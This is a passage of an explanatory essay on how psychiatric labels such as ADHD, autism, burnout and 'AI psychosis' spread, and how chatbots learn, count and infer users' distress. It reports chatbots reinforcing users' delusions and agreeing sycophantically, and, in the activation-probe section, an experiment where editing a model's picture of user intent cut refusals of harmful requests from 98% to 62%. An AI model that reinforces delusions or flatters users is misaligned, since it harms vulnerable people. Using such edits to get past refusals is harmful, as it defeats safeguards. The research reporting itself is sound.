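The newest figures, which cover adults, come from *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010* (Sadik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2026). In the UK, new autism diagnoses rose from 0.6 per 10,000 adults a year in 2010 to 6.4 in 2023. In Sweden, they rose from 4.3 to 6.5 by 2021. By the end of the study period, about 4% of people aged 16 to 20 in each country had a diagnosis, whereas population surveys find autism in roughly 1% of people. The medical histories of newly diagnosed adults also changed. In the UK, the share with a record of epilepsy fell from 10% to 4%, and the share with a record of anxiety rose from 28.7% to 58.3%. Anxiety became more common among adults without autism too, but the gap between the groups widened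 from about 20 to 36 percentage points.

This resembles the return arc in Hacking's account, because a clinician who learns about autism from recent patients will form a different picture of it from one who trained in 2010. Sadik and colleagues can't say whether the new picture is better. Doctors may now recognise people they used to overlook, especially women, who overtook men in new diagnoses in both countries. They may also be mistaking social anxiety and similar problems for autism. Diagnoses rose faster among white people in the UK and among people with Swedish-born parents in Sweden, so the researchers suspect that culture or unequal access to care plays a part.

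England's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) found the same divergence in official data. The number of children and young people waiting for an ADHD assessment rose from about 21,000 in April 2019 to about 270,000 in December 2025, but the best population surveys show no comparable increase in symptoms. Three national surveys estimated that 1.0% of adults were autistic in 2007, 0.7% in 2014 and 0.9% in 2023–24. These are provisional figures from the review's interim report; the final report followed in October 2026.

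Anxiety and depression are different, because at least part of their rise is probably a change in people's mental health. According to the same review, the share of English adults with a common mental disorder rose from 15–16% in the early 1990s to about 23% by the mid-2020s, in surveys that include people who have not seen a doctor. Difficulty with everyday life has also increased among people who report high distress, which a new vocabulary alone would not obviously produce.

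### Can awareness alone change what people report?

In 2023 the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis, which holds that efforts to raise awareness of mental illness contribute to the rise in reported problems. Some people recognise a real disorder they had overlooked. Others begin to interpret milder distress as a disorder, and may then avoid things or watch themselves in ways that make the distress worse. Higher reported rates then prompt more awareness campaigns, creating a feedback loop.

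The prevalence inflation hypothesis builds on concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of ideas such as trauma and mental disorder to cover new kinds of experience and milder ones. The hypothesis adds a claim, testable by experiment, about what happens to people who apply the broader concepts to themselves.

Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Inform and do no harm*, randomly assigned 215 people aged 18 to 25, in small groups, to one of three workshops. None of the participants had a psychiatric diagnosis, and all scored below a high-risk cut-off for ADHD. The first workshop covered ADHD, including its hidden signs and a video of a well-known advocate talking about her own diagnosis. A second workshop added ten minutes on the nocebo effect, in which people who expect to be unwell notice ordinary lapses and count them as symptoms. The control workshop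 was about sleep and dreams. Participants rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the share who chose 3 or higher.

| Workshop | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with the nocebo lesson | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep and dreams | 29% | 27% | 30% |

The ADHD group's overall symptom scores did not change. Like Nora, they had changed how they described themselves but not what they reported experiencing.

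The result is easy to overstate because a score of 3 is the middle of the scale, so some of the 58% had gone only from disagreeing to being unsure. The ADHD workshop also ended with a writing exercise on whether participants' own symptoms might mean they had ADHD, just before they rated the statement. That could have inflated the first result, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 52% a week later. The researchers also shortened the symptom questionnaire's time frame from six months to one week, which they acknowledge may have hidden a small change.

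In earlier experiments reviewed by Sandra and colleagues, what people were told about a condition usually affected whether they thought they had it, but only sometimes affected their symptoms. A broader definition of trauma led people to count a mildly distressing experience as traumatic, but did not make them more anxious. Social media posts that normalised anxiety disorders led healthy people to say they had one, again without making them more anxious. People taught about sham conditions, such as sensitivity to electromagnetic fields, also diagnosed themselves with these, but reported symptoms in only some of the studies.

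*Effect of community members' willingness to disclose a mental disorder* (Jorm, Mackinnon and colleagues, 2019) found no evidence that people report more symptoms once they feel freer to talk about mental illness. It used data from two Australian trials, with 1,643 school students and 608 public servants, that compared training in mental health first aid with ordinary first aid. The mental health course made people more willing to tell someone about a problem, but a year later it had made no difference to their scores on a standard scale of distress. Among the students, the estimated effect on distress through willingness to disclose was −0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.01.

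This counts against the idea that openness alone inflates survey results, at least for common symptoms. It is weaker evidence about labels, because Jorm and colleagues measured whether people would tell someone about a problem, not whether they thought they had a disorder. The two trials are compatible, since neither found a change in symptom scores.

Trials of school lessons are harder to interpret because the lessons usually teach coping skills along with the vocabulary. The British MYRIAD trial, with more than 8,000 pupils, found mindfulness lessons no better than schools' usual social and emotional teaching. Sandra and colleagues also cite school programmes after which pupils reported lower wellbeing or more emotional difficulties. Pupils may feel worse after such a course because they have adopted a label or because they have spent eight weeks thinking about their worries.

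Other evidence suggests that awareness can't explain most of the rise in young people's distress. *Secular trends in mental health problems among young people in Norway* points out that if people had started interpreting survey questions differently, the relationships between answers to different questions should have changed, and so far they haven't. In England, the regions where attitudes to mental illness improved were not the ones where self-reported problems rose. *More Treatment, but Not Less Anxiety and Mood Disorders* adds that looser labelling is unlikely to have much effect on surveys in which trained interviewers ask fixed questions about symptoms.

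Users' chats lack that safeguard. Nobody asks Nora a fixed set of questions there, and people's own labels for themselves changed the most in the ADHD experiment.

### Patients who arrive with a diagnosis in mind

A label can also affect the assessment that is supposed to check it. In *Increasing self- and desired psychiatric diagnoses among emerging adults*, Neumann, Steiner-Hofbauer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 93 clinical psychologists in Austria about patients who had diagnosed themselves or wanted a specific diagnosis. Sixty-eight said they saw self-diagnosed patients more often than before, and 70 said the same of patients who wanted a specific diagnosis. None reported a decrease in either. The psychologists named ADHD by far the most often as the diagnosis patients wanted, followed by autism.

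The psychologists thought that most of these patients wanted relief from guilt, confirmation of an identity or recognition from others, and less often mentioned access to treatment as a motive. Some patients rejected an unexpected result or went to another clinician. Others had answered the assessment questions with the diagnosis in mind. This is criterion endogeneity without AI, because the label may have helped produce its own evidence.

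The survey can't show how common any of this is. The researchers emailed about 5,500 psychologists, and fewer than one in fifty took part. Many of the others may not have done enough assessments to qualify, but psychologists who had noticed a change had more reason to answer. Respondents were also comparing the present with their memory of an unspecified past. A patient who arrives sure that she has ADHD may also be right.

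### "AI psychosis", a label still in the making

Researchers reconstructed the early years of most older diagnoses afterwards, but "AI psychosis" is in its early years now. The term became popular in 2025, mainly through news reports, and refers to psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse during intensive chatbot use. In most reported cases the symptoms are delusions, which a chatbot may reinforce by agreeing with them. No diagnostic manual recognises AI psychosis. In *An Echo Chamber of One* (August 2026), Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues ask whether one should.

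They give several reasons in favour. A name might help clinicians notice a pattern they would otherwise miss, and agreed criteria would let researchers count cases and compare treatments. Regulators could monitor harm from chatbots much as they monitor the side effects of drugs, and developers would find the problem harder to ignore. The reported cases also look somewhat unusual. They seldom involve the hallucinations and disorganised speech common in other psychotic illnesses, and the chatbot helps to build the delusion, unlike a television that someone believes is sending messages.

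One objection to making "AI psychosis" a diagnosis is that the word "psychosis" is too narrow, since the public also applies the term to mania and to intense emotional dependence on a chatbot. The term also implies that AI caused the illness, which nobody has established. People who were becoming psychotic anyway might have had delusions about the technology they were using. Existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, may already fit, with chatbot use recorded as a contributing stress. The evidence consists mostly of news stories and individual case reports, and journalists are most likely to hear about dramatic cases.

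There is no reliable count of people who became ill because of ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure would include people who were already ill before they used it.

The objections to the name are stronger than those to studying the problem. Researchers can agree on what to record before deciding whether they have found a new disorder. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which describes what clinicians have seen without claiming a cause, and they leave open whether it should be added to the diagnostic manuals.

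Their last reason for caution is Hacking's looping effect. People may start to interpret their experiences through a label they found online or got from a chatbot. The older histories have no counterpart to the chatbot. Readers of *Sybil* learned about multiple personality from a book, which couldn't respond to their own symptoms. Someone who worries about her chatbot use can ask the chatbot whether she has AI psychosis, and its answer can draw on the news reports that made the term popular.

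Au Yeung and colleagues also recommend that clinicians routinely ask patients with new psychosis about their use of AI. This is sensible, but it will raise the number of recorded cases even if nothing else changes, as the wider register did for autism in Denmark. To tell a real increase from better recording, clinicians would have to ask the same questions of every new patient with psychosis, including those who have never mentioned a chatbot, and keep the questions the same for years.

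## How categories of distress enter an assistant

Nora's assistant learned the word "burnout" in pre-training, and post-training then affected how readily it would suggest the word to users. Separate safety software checks conversations for a few severe kinds of distress as they happen. Different people designed the training stages and the software for different purposes, so an assistant has no single definition of most of the conditions it can name.

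### Web text and clinical manuals

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data. The company's web crawler doesn't enter pages that require a password or sign-in. It can therefore collect years of posts from an open forum about depression, but none from a support group that makes its members log in.

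Tahseen, a psychiatrist, suggests in *When AI Colludes* (2026) that severely depressed people, who tend to withdraw, are probably under-represented in public text or write differently in it. This is a clinical hypothesis that nobody has tested in a real corpus. If she is right, models learn what depression sounds like mostly from people well enough to post about it.

The training data also includes clinical manuals, directly or through the many websites that restate them. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, describes burnout as a result of chronic stress at work, with exhaustion, growing distance from the job and a sense of getting less done. It classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. The main American manual, the DSM, has no burnout diagnosis. People on forums also say they are burnt out from exams, parenting or caring for a sick relative. A model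 learns from all of these uses, and Nora can't tell which of them shaped the reply she gets.

### From a forum sentence to a training label

Researchers also build datasets that mark people as ill or well. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions*, a survey of language models in mental health, describe detecting depression from social media posts as typical of the field's first phase. A program that does this has to learn from labelled examples. Clinical records are private, so many researchers use people who announce a diagnosis in public. Glen Coppersmith, Mark Dredze and Craig Harman did this with Twitter in 2014. Andrew Yates, Arman Cohan and Nazli Goharian applied the idea to Reddit, a large collection of topic forums, in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (2017). Their procedure went roughly like this:

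1. Software searched public posts for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with depression".
2. Three lay annotators read the matches and threw out hypotheticals, denials and quotations from other people. At least two had to agree that the writer was claiming a diagnosis.
3. The roughly 9,000 users who passed received the label "diagnosed".
4. About 107,000 users with similar posting habits became the comparison group. None had posted in a mental health forum or used words related to depression.
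5. The researchers deleted the diagnosed users' posts that mentioned depression or appeared in mental health forums, so that a program couldn't succeed just by looking for the word.
6. A program then learned which patterns in the remaining posts separated the two groups.

The annotators checked whether a person claimed a diagnosis, but nobody verified that the claim was true. The self-description became the ground truth, the answer used to score the program. Because of the deletions in step 5, the program can also apply the label to people who have never used it themselves. If people who announce a diagnosis also write a lot about sleep and dreading Mondays, the program may flag Nora for writing about them too.

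In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Sindhu Ernala and colleagues tested how well such stand-ins work for schizophrenia. Programs trained on the stand-ins performed well on other people chosen the same way, but poorly on actual patients.

Such labels also change with fashions in self-description. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80 of every 100 people who announced a depression diagnosis in 2012 were severely ill, and that by 2025 only 40 were, because people with milder trouble had become more likely to seek a diagnosis and mention it. A program trained on the later group would learn that milder language indicates depression. Its accuracy score wouldn't reveal the change, because the program would be tested on people from the same later group. The comparison group would change too, because as more people mention their mental health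 in passing, those who never do become a more unusual group.

The phrase "I was diagnosed" offers some protection. The ADHD workshop that Sandra and colleagues ran made participants more likely to believe they had ADHD, but an honest participant still couldn't have written that a doctor had diagnosed it. The protection is incomplete because doctors' diagnoses change too. British adults newly diagnosed with autism in 2023 had different medical histories from those diagnosed in 2010, so "I was diagnosed" would truthfully describe rather different people in those two years.

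These datasets are mostly used for specialised detectors and research models, and developers don't publish lists of training data that would show whether ChatGPT or Claude was trained on them. They are less necessary for a general assistant, which can learn from the original forum posts in pre-training. Annotators haven't labelled those posts, so "I'm so depressed" counts as much as an announcement of a diagnosis.

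### Ratings, rules and filters

After pre-training, a model could continue Nora's message in many ways, and ratings make some of them more likely. Typically, a rater picks the better of two replies to the same message, and training then favours replies like it. One reply to Nora might name burnout and list its signs. Another might ask how long she has been tired and whether she has seen a doctor. If raters tend to pick the reply that names burnout because it is more satisfying to read, later users will get a label sooner, even though no one intended this.

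Anthropic has crowd workers make such choices. In an account of how it protects users' wellbeing, Anthropic says it defines an appropriate reply by combining people's preferences with data based on its own thinking about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a larger role for clinicians. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. With only two options, raters would agree fairly often by chance, so the standard the model learned from is uncertain.

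Developers also write rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a rule against affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress. Anthropic's rules are in Claude's constitution, and a model can apply them in place of a human rater. For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers invented conversations about relationships, had Claude write two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against the constitution. The next model was sycophantic half as often when giving relationship advice, though other training changes may have contributed.

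Rules like these can make the words a user hears differ from the label a company uses internally. As part of its work on psychosis and mania, OpenAI published a sample reply to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply mentions neither condition. It tells him that stress and anxiety can make normal things feel hostile, and that his experience can be "a sign your brain is overloaded". That may well be the kindest thing to write, but it also means that a person whom OpenAI counts under psychosis may come away describing himself as stressed.

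Safety classifiers, smaller models that scan conversations as they happen, act last. Anthropic's looks for suicide and self-harm and shows a banner with helplines when it finds them. It includes fiction, so novelists sometimes see the banner too. OpenAI has described the opposite mistake, in which content it should have blocked got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

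### What the companies count

Companies began to look for distress systematically only after trouble had appeared. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In October 2025 the company published estimates for three categories.

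| OpenAI's category | What it covers | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a mental health emergency of this kind | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | For users, explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent; for messages, implicit signs of suicidal thoughts as well | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

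ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is around 1.2 million people. The categories overlap, and the counts are uncertain because the conditions are rare. Suppose that 7 in every 10,000 users are psychotic or manic, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. For every 10,000 users, it would flag about six who are ill and ten who are not. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

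OpenAI wrote the definitions, and outside mental health and safety experts reviewed them. The categories of psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking come from clinical practice. Emotional reliance is not a diagnosis in either of the main diagnostic manuals. OpenAI defines it by signs such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A company that sells a chatbot has thus helped define unhealthy attachment to one. It probably has the best data on the question, but it also has a financial interest in where the limit of healthy use is set.

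OpenAI's published list has no separate category for depression, which the company explains by saying that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form. Anxiety, grief, trauma and burnout are also missing. The "mental health" test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers isolated delusions, psychosis and mania, so Nora's message wouldn't belong in it. Concentrating on emergencies is reasonable, since a bad reply to a suicidal person can lead to a death. But the ordinary words for distress, which far more people could adopt, have no published definition, and a company that counts only emergencies wouldn't notice if its assistant began to say "burnout" twice as often.

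The updated model's score on the "mental health" test, which other models graded, rose from 27% to 93%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so part of the gap comes from how it chose the questions. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable replies.

Both new categories have lasted. OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests, beginning with the models that followed. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week and described new tests that simulate long conversations, but gave no new estimates of distress. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes that carry warning signs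 from one conversation to another. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

Anthropic's published categories are harder to compare with these. Its September 2026 system card reports tests of replies about suicide and self-harm and about disordered eating, which OpenAI's October list lacked. Its studies of how people use Claude sort conversations by purpose or subject. A 2025 study drew on a sample of about 4.5 million conversations, according to an Anthropic appendix. The researchers wrote their own definitions for the software that sorted them. They classed 2.9% as "affective use", according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). The 2026 study of personal guidance sorted each conversation by its most prominent topic into one of nine areas of life, including career, relationships, and health and wellness. Nora's dread of work could go under career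 or health, and neither category would record that she was in distress.

Estimates of how many chatbot conversations concern mental health can vary greatly with the definition used. *Defining mental health use of AI* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study by Ryan McBain and colleagues that applied two definitions to the same 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.21% qualified when a conversation had to involve an identifiable person seeking help with a psychological problem, compared with 4.90% when any mental health content was enough. The software that classified the conversations had a specificity of 95% against human coders, so it wrongly flagged about one in twenty of the conversations that the coders had ruled out. If that error rate held across the whole collection under the broad definition, false positives alone could produce a figure near 4.90%. The study is therefore better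 evidence that definitions matter than of how common such conversations are.

### Which labels models give too often, and too rarely

In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give people the right label, which the counts above don't show. They used transcripts of first-person life stories from seven Polish speakers. Three had borderline personality disorder, which typically involves unstable moods and relationships. Three had narcissistic personality disorder, marked by grandiosity and a need for admiration, and one was a healthy volunteer. Four clinicians had confirmed each patient's diagnosis, a much firmer standard than a sentence on a forum. Sixteen models and variants, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, read each transcript three times. Three psychiatrists and three psychotherapists, who had never met the patients, read each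 one once.

| | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases identified | 97.9% | 66.7% |
| Borderline diagnoses that were correct | 72.7% | 100% |
| Narcissistic cases identified | 3.5% | 33.3% |
| Healthy volunteer identified as healthy | 87.5% | 60% |

The models gave the borderline label too often and almost never gave the narcissistic one. They also diagnosed avoidant personality disorder, a pattern of extreme shyness and fear of rejection, in 16% of readings, although none of the seven had that diagnosis. Individual models erred in different directions. GPT-4o, for example, called a patient healthy in 10 of its 18 readings of patients' stories.

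The models got more diagnoses right on average than the clinicians, but the clinicians would have come out ahead on a sample with more narcissistic patients. Twelve of the sixteen models scored exactly 12 out of 21, the score a model would get by always recognising the borderline patients and the volunteer and always missing the narcissistic patients. The clinicians also agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, probably in part because they had only a transcript and could not question the patient. They admitted to guessing in 19% of their diagnoses, while the models never admitted to guessing.

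Drożdż and colleagues suspect that post-training explains why the models missed narcissism. "Narcissist" is an insult as well as a diagnosis, and raters reward agreeable replies, so a model may have learned not to say it to someone telling their own story. The models judged the severity of these patients' problems correctly more often than the clinicians did (41% against 22%), which supports this explanation because it suggests that they detected a problem without naming it. The study did not test the explanation directly by giving the same transcripts to a model before and after post-training. If it is right, people will learn flattering or neutral labels from assistants more readily than unflattering ones, regardless of which fit them better.

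Seven people is a very small sample, and developers have since replaced most of these models. The task also told the models to diagnose, which Nora didn't ask for. The healthy volunteer reported no symptoms, so that case doesn't show how often models mistake ordinary distress for illness. A fair test would mix messages from people who are grieving, overworked or unhappily married with messages from patients, and count both the healthy people who receive a diagnosis and the patients who don't.

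Evidence on how models treat less familiar ways of expressing distress is also indirect. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Sunny Rai and colleagues compared the Facebook posts of Black and white Americans who had filled in a depression questionnaire. Frequent use of "I" was associated with depression among the white participants but not among the Black ones. Programs that predicted depression from language performed worse for Black participants, even when trained on Black participants' posts. All the participants lived in one country and wrote in English. The differences may be larger for a depressed patient in China who complains mainly of headaches and dizziness. To find out, researchers would have to give assistants that complaint and see whether they suggest depression, a physical illness or neither.

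*The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) gives a general reason to expect such errors. A language model tends to produce the reply that would suit the typical writer of a message, as represented in its training text. The paper's example is a man with paranoid schizophrenia who writes that a cartel is after him. Advice to hide or call the police would suit most people who wrote that, but would reinforce his delusion. The argument is conceptual, and developers have since trained against the plainest cases, as OpenAI's reply about the aircraft shows. It still applies when a message is believable, because cartels do pursue some people and the text alone doesn't show whether the writer is one of them.

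### Does training reward uncritical agreement?

Psychiatrists use the word "collusion" when a clinician accepts a patient's unreliable account without checking it against observation, other people's accounts or the usual course of an illness. An account can be unreliable even if the patient isn't lying. Someone facing detention in hospital may play down symptoms, and someone who has spent years in institutions may have absorbed the institution's way of describing their needs. Tahseen argues that AI systems can do something similar when nobody has assessed how reliable the input is, training rewards agreement with it, and nothing in the system checks it.

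She thinks the comparison fits pre-training worst, because the problem there is the mix of texts, not reinforced agreement. It fits best in preference ratings and in conversations with the finished assistant. A rater who reads a message from someone certain that her colleagues are plotting against her has no other information about the situation, and may prefer the reply that takes her side.

Tahseen cites an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations, in which researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto looked for potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had come to believe something false. Anthropic also found that Claude resisted users'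 requests in fewer than 10% of coaching or counselling conversations. That figure doesn't show how often Claude was wrong to go along, since most people's accounts of their own lives may be accurate enough to accept.

How readily a model agrees with users depends partly on developers' decisions in post-training. Anthropic gave its late-2025 models old conversations in which earlier versions might have been sycophantic, to see whether they would change course. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, and Opus 4.5 only 10%. The company had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this sometimes felt excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. The conversations covered many subjects besides distress.

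Tahseen acknowledges that her paper is conceptual and that the benefit of involving clinicians is unproven. Nobody has compared the accounts in a preference dataset with clinical assessments of the people who wrote them, or shown that models trained on less reliable accounts handle distress worse. Tahseen proposes that clinicians write guidelines for when raters should prefer a reply that challenges an account, and that developers test models before and after training on the resulting ratings. The guidelines would be hard to write, because OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about replies and those in the Polish study agreed little about diagnoses.

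Collusion also explains only some of the ways a label could spread. If a user says she has ADHD, an assistant trained to agree will probably adopt the word and build on it. Nora hadn't given herself a label, so an assistant that accepted her account uncritically would have kept talking about tiredness and dread. The suggestion of burnout therefore most likely came from the assistant's pre-training.

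## How an assistant forms and keeps a description of its user

Nora's assistant can hold a description of her in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a conversation, and in a saved note if the product has a memory feature. Activations don't carry over to a new chat, where the model computes new ones from the text it receives. A note is ordinary text that stays until Nora or the assistant changes it.

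Nora can open her settings and read her notes, but she can't see the activations. Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's or Claude's activations either, so most of the research uses smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### What a linear probe measures

At each layer of a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, the activations at a given point in the text form a list of 4,096 numbers, called the hidden state. Usually no single number means "stressed" or "teenager". A linear probe tests whether the list as a whole carries such information. A researcher collects conversations with known labels, say a thousand from stressed users and a thousand from calm ones, and records the hidden state at the end of each. Software then finds a weight for every number in the list. For a new conversation, the probe computes a weighted sum:

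$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

If $s$ is above zero, the probe outputs "stressed". If the probe is usually right about conversations it was not trained on, the hidden state contains the information in a form that simple addition can extract. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful program might compute the answer itself instead of extracting it from the hidden state.

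In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes were right 94–98% of the time. The group also built a dashboard whose sliders move as the model's estimate of the user changes. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, explains that mentioning a transistor radio might move the age slider to "older adult". The same group's *What Kind of User Are You?* later reported similar patterns in several open-weight chatbots.

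### How much the wording gives away

A model computes its activations from the user's words, so a probe may only be detecting those words. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested this by training a classifier on the same conversations without a language model. The classifier used the frequencies of single words, pairs of words and short strings of letters. The table compares its accuracy with that of the 2024 probes.

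| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Wording alone | 2024 probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% |

Every difference between the last two columns is within the margin of error, probably because the conversations came from GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat playing users with a given attribute, rather than from real users. A model playing a teenager will probably mention homework. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style.

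The reanalysis refutes the argument that the probes' accuracy shows an internal model of the user. As Garg acknowledges, it doesn't rule out such a model, because the probes would be just as accurate if Llama-2-Chat did form one. It also leaves open whether a language model uses the information the probes detect, which researchers can test only by changing the activations and observing whether its responses change.

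Garg found better evidence in a different set of probes, which distinguish true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish–English translation, while a classifier based on wording did no better than chance. Researchers could test for distress in a similar way by training a probe on messages from people who say outright that they are stressed, then trying it on messages from people like Nora who describe their trouble in other words.

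### Belief Self-Distillation

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the labels from the model itself instead of using role-played users. They gave it real conversations followed by multiple-choice questions, such as which emotional state best describes this user, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They varied the wording and order of the options so that neither would determine the answer. They call the averaged probabilities the model's beliefs about the user, though these may be wrong.

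The method then uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, whose parameters never change.

1. The teacher processes the conversation. A matrix $A$ compresses its hidden state $h_T$ from 4,096 numbers into a "user vector" of 128: $v = A h_T$.
2. The student receives only a question about the user. A second matrix, $B$, expands the vector to full length and adds it to the student's hidden state: $\tilde{h}_S = h_S + Bv$.
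3. The student answers. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ to minimise $D_{KL}(b \,\|\, \hat{b})$, a measure of how far the student's probabilities $\hat{b}$ are from the beliefs $b$ that the model gave with the whole conversation in view.

The student never receives the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user must have come through those 128 numbers. Researchers can read the vector by training probes on it, and those probes did nearly as well as probes trained on the full hidden state.

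They can also edit it. To make the model treat a calm user as stressed, they subtract the average vector for calm users from the average for stressed users and add the difference to the activations through $B$. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits flipped 78% of the model's answers about the chosen attribute. Equally large edits computed from the raw hidden state flipped 21%, and random ones flipped 13%. The advantage was smaller in Qwen3-8B (51% against 38%) and OLMo-3-7B (44% against 21%).

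The 78% needs some qualification. The edits were imprecise and also changed 37% of answers about other attributes. Training had tuned $B$ to influence multiple-choice answers like these, which gave it an advantage over the raw hidden state. A model could also change its answers about a user without treating that user differently.

In a further experiment, Holmov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests and edited its activations to make the user's intent seem benign. The model's refusals fell from 98% to 62%, although the requests were identical. Random edits and edits to the user's gender reduced refusals only to 87%. This experiment is close to the test that *Mental AI* proposes for whether an interpretation affects the reply, and it shows that the model's interpretation of a user's intent does.

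It is less clear whether the same holds for distress. Only one of the study's 13 attributes is emotional, and its possible values are neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited. The others include income, politics and trust in AI. No attribute corresponds to burnout or depression, and the conversations were mostly ordinary chats and attempts to get harmful answers. OLMo-3-7B classified 82% of the users as neutral.

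The three models also represented users in similar ways. When the researchers rotated a user vector from one model to fit a second, the second model's description changed to match the first's in 53–54% of cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. If descriptions of distress are as similar across companies' models, several assistants might misread the same people in the same way, and switching assistants would be less likely to give Nora an independent opinion.

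### Probes for distress

Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce warn in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025) that an assistant may infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. They trained decoders to extract such inferences from the model's activations, which worked better than asking the model directly. An assistant may therefore act on a guess that a user is paranoid without ever mentioning it.

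The most direct study of distress is *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* by Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026). They split 472 posts from five Reddit communities into short fragments and fed these one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, as if a person were gradually explaining a problem. At every turn, probes estimated whether the model's activations indicated no distress, mild distress, or moderate or greater distress. Another language model supplied the labels used to train the probes.

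Llama's probes indicated more distress than human readers saw. In posts where the readers had seen none, the probes indicated no distress on only 17.6% of turns, mild distress on 55.4%, and something stronger on the rest. The comparison is slightly unfair because the people rated whole posts and the probes rated each turn, but it suggests that the probes could rate a message like Nora's as more serious than a friend would.

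Llama offered facts or skills in 35.8% of replies when estimated distress was absent, and in 8.3% when it was moderate or greater. OLMo's rate also fell. Llama affirmed the user's point of view more often as estimated distress rose, and OLMo did not, but human annotators often disagreed about what counted as affirmation.

Star and colleagues did not edit the distress signal, so it may not have caused the change in replies. A message written in despair may give an assistant less opportunity to teach than a question about daycare. Garg's objection also applies, since the wording alone might predict the probes' labels. The models were also told not to diagnose, so the study can't show whether a high distress reading makes an assistant more likely to suggest a word like "burnout". To test this, researchers would have to remove that instruction, edit the distress signal while keeping the user's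 message the same, and count how often the replies named a condition.

Such an experiment would also have to establish whose distress the signal represents. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear and attribute it to a fictional character, to the user or to a persona in the conversation. If Nora asked for help with a short story about an exhausted nurse, a probe might detect exhaustion even if the model had inferred nothing about Nora.

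These models are all small, and evidence about larger ones comes mostly from their behaviour. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User Awareness in Frontier Models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a recognised AI researcher. This supports the general idea that inferences about users affect replies, but inferring that a user is a known researcher is very different from inferring that a stranger is in a low mood.

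### What ChatGPT has saved about people

A memory feature leaves a written record. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines data that 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, had requested under European privacy law and donated. ChatGPT saved memories with an internal tool called "bio", so the researchers searched the data for its entries. They found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the users and traced each to the message that had prompted it.

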